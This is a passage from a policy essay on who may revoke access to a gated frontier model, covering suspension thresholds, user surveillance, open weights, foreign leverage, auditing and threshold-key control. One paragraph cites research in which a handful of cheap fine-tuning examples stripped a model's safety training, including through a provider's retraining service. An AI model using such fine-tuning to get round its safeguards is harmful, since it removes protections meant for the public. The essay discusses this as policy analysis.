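If H is 99 times C, the developer should act on anything above a 1% chance, so an alarm indicating an 8% chance justifies a suspension. Supporters of strict control reason similarly, because a suspension, unlike a leak, can be reversed. But H includes only harm that the suspension would prevent. H might be a tenth as large if the laboratory has probably copied the weights already or can switch to an open model. The threshold would then rise to about 9%, and the same alarm would no longer justify a suspension. The June dispute was largely about the size of H.

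Supporters of a government veto can also argue that someone other than the developer should be able to intervene, because a company loses money by withdrawing a product it has just launched. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written earlier that month that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

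### Surveillance and exclusion

More precise revocation requires more information about users. To obey the June order without cutting off Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality. National Law Review points out that the duty could extend to people who reach a model indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated agent. Laboratory 12 might therefore have to record the nationality of everyone whose request could reach the model. Anthropic had already begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards.

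Ansari describes a proposal for less intrusive monitoring, in which cloud companies would count the chip-hours each customer uses and issue warnings as the total approached a legal limit, without reading the customer's data. This could reveal a large training run, but it could not reveal that someone had asked a model a few questions about a toxin.

Approval lists also favour organisations that officials already know. An unfamiliar laboratory may be as trustworthy as a large company but have no lawyers to pursue its application. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) extends this objection to whole countries, citing a finding that only 39 host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer GPUs there. Open models that run on modest hardware give the rest one of their few ways to build their own AI services.

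Gomes also argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people toward smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools, where nobody can monitor them. The evidence is only suggestive. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips, but that network was evading controls on hardware. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that people break workplace rules, but it doesn't show that they would obtain a dangerous model if they were refused access.

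Supporters of restriction reply that a downloaded model has no effective safeguards. Gomes acknowledges research in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. The researchers also did this to a closed model through its provider's retraining service, so Gomes concludes that restricting downloads misses part of the problem. But a provider can screen the examples or close the service, and it can do neither once someone has the weights.

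Gomes prefers wide distribution with protection built into the hardware, which is similar to the gating considered here. This would not immediately help the countries Gomes worries about, because many of them lack the necessary chips. A developer could help by paying for approved servers in a regional data centre that several universities share.

### Foreign leverage and outside scrutiny

A country that depends on a gated model can lose access if another government orders the model withdrawn. The June order applied to American allies as well as rivals, and President Trump refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. A government could also threaten to cut off an exported model's leases during a trade dispute. It couldn't make this threat over open weights that a country already has, but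 a country that relies on Chinese open models could still lose access to future versions under the draft controls.

The exporting government can argue that it needs the power to stop a dangerous model from running because it would bear some of the blame, and perhaps some of the harm, if a foreign laboratory leaked the model. Without that power, it might forbid the export altogether, which would leave the foreign laboratory no better off.

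Restriction also makes it harder for outsiders to examine a model. In July 2026, NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with Microsoft, Hugging Face and dozens of other organisations. The alliance argues that security teams need models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. Shivam notes that NVIDIA has a commercial interest in open models, because wider use of them sells more chips.

While Fable 5 was offline, its ordinary users could not run their own tests to judge whether the government or Anthropic was right. Approved auditors could do some of this testing. The Commerce Department's testers examined the model's old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that they found both extraordinarily strong. But an auditor whose access depends on the developer has a reason to soften its criticism, so the developer should not be able to revoke that access unilaterally.

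### Limiting the power to revoke

A laboratory can't contest a decision without knowing the reason for it. Commerce does not normally publish its "is informed" letters, and the public saw Anthropic's only because Bloomberg obtained it four days later. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies. Officials have some reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of a security flaw could help attackers. But they could publish a decision's scope, legal basis and expiry date immediately, give the technical evidence to the laboratory and an independent reviewer in confidence, and release the rest once the flaw is fixed.

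The reviewer would also need a standard to judge by. Anthropic has proposed scoring each method of getting around a model's safeguards on four questions:

- How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How easily can someone turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find it?

A panel could use similar questions to decide how urgent a revocation is. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first question, since other models could do the same.

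A full hearing would take too long to stop a laboratory that is already copying the weights. The developer or a regulator could therefore be allowed to suspend access for 72 hours without anyone else's approval. The laboratory would then get its access back unless a panel had seen the evidence and agreed to an extension. If the developer suspended all 200 laboratories by mistake, the laboratories would lose 600 laboratory-days in total, compared with 3,600 if the stoppage lasted 18 days. The panel would need to be able to extend a suspension more than once, because a real flaw may take weeks to fix.

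A fallback model would reduce the damage to honest users who lose access. When Fable 5's filter blocks a request, Anthropic sends the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. A hospital could similarly keep a weaker, ungated model ready for when it has no valid lease. The developer could also record each suspension and the result of any appeal in the registry's public log, so that outsiders could see how often its suspensions were mistaken.

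Shared control would prevent any one organisation from making the final decision. Suppose five organisations oversee the broker, and three of them must approve each renewal. They can divide the broker's signing key, s, using a curve with two random numbers, a and b:

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

The first organisation receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on. Any three points determine the curve and therefore s, its value at x = 0. With the arithmetic cryptographers use for this, two points reveal nothing about s. A related technique, the threshold signature, lets three organisations sign together without assembling the whole key.

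The number of signatures required affects who can end access and how often the system fails. The table assumes that each organisation is unreachable 1% of the time, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals that end access | Chance that renewal is unavailable | Shares a thief must steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.001% | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 4.9% | 5 |

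Requiring all five signatures would let any one member shut down every laboratory by refusing to sign. Requiring three of five is a better compromise, provided the members are independent. If all five were American, the US government could order them all to refuse. Limiting each country to two members would prevent any government from using its own members to stop the model or keep it running.

An export order could override this arrangement, because the developer would still have to obey its own government. If the US government told an American developer to stop supplying a laboratory, but three foreign members kept renewing the laboratory's lease, the developer could be breaking the law. The government might refuse to license the export unless it could shut off the model on its own. One possible compromise would let the government suspend the model for 72 hours in an emergency, but a government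 that considered the model dangerous enough would probably insist on being able to extend the suspension.
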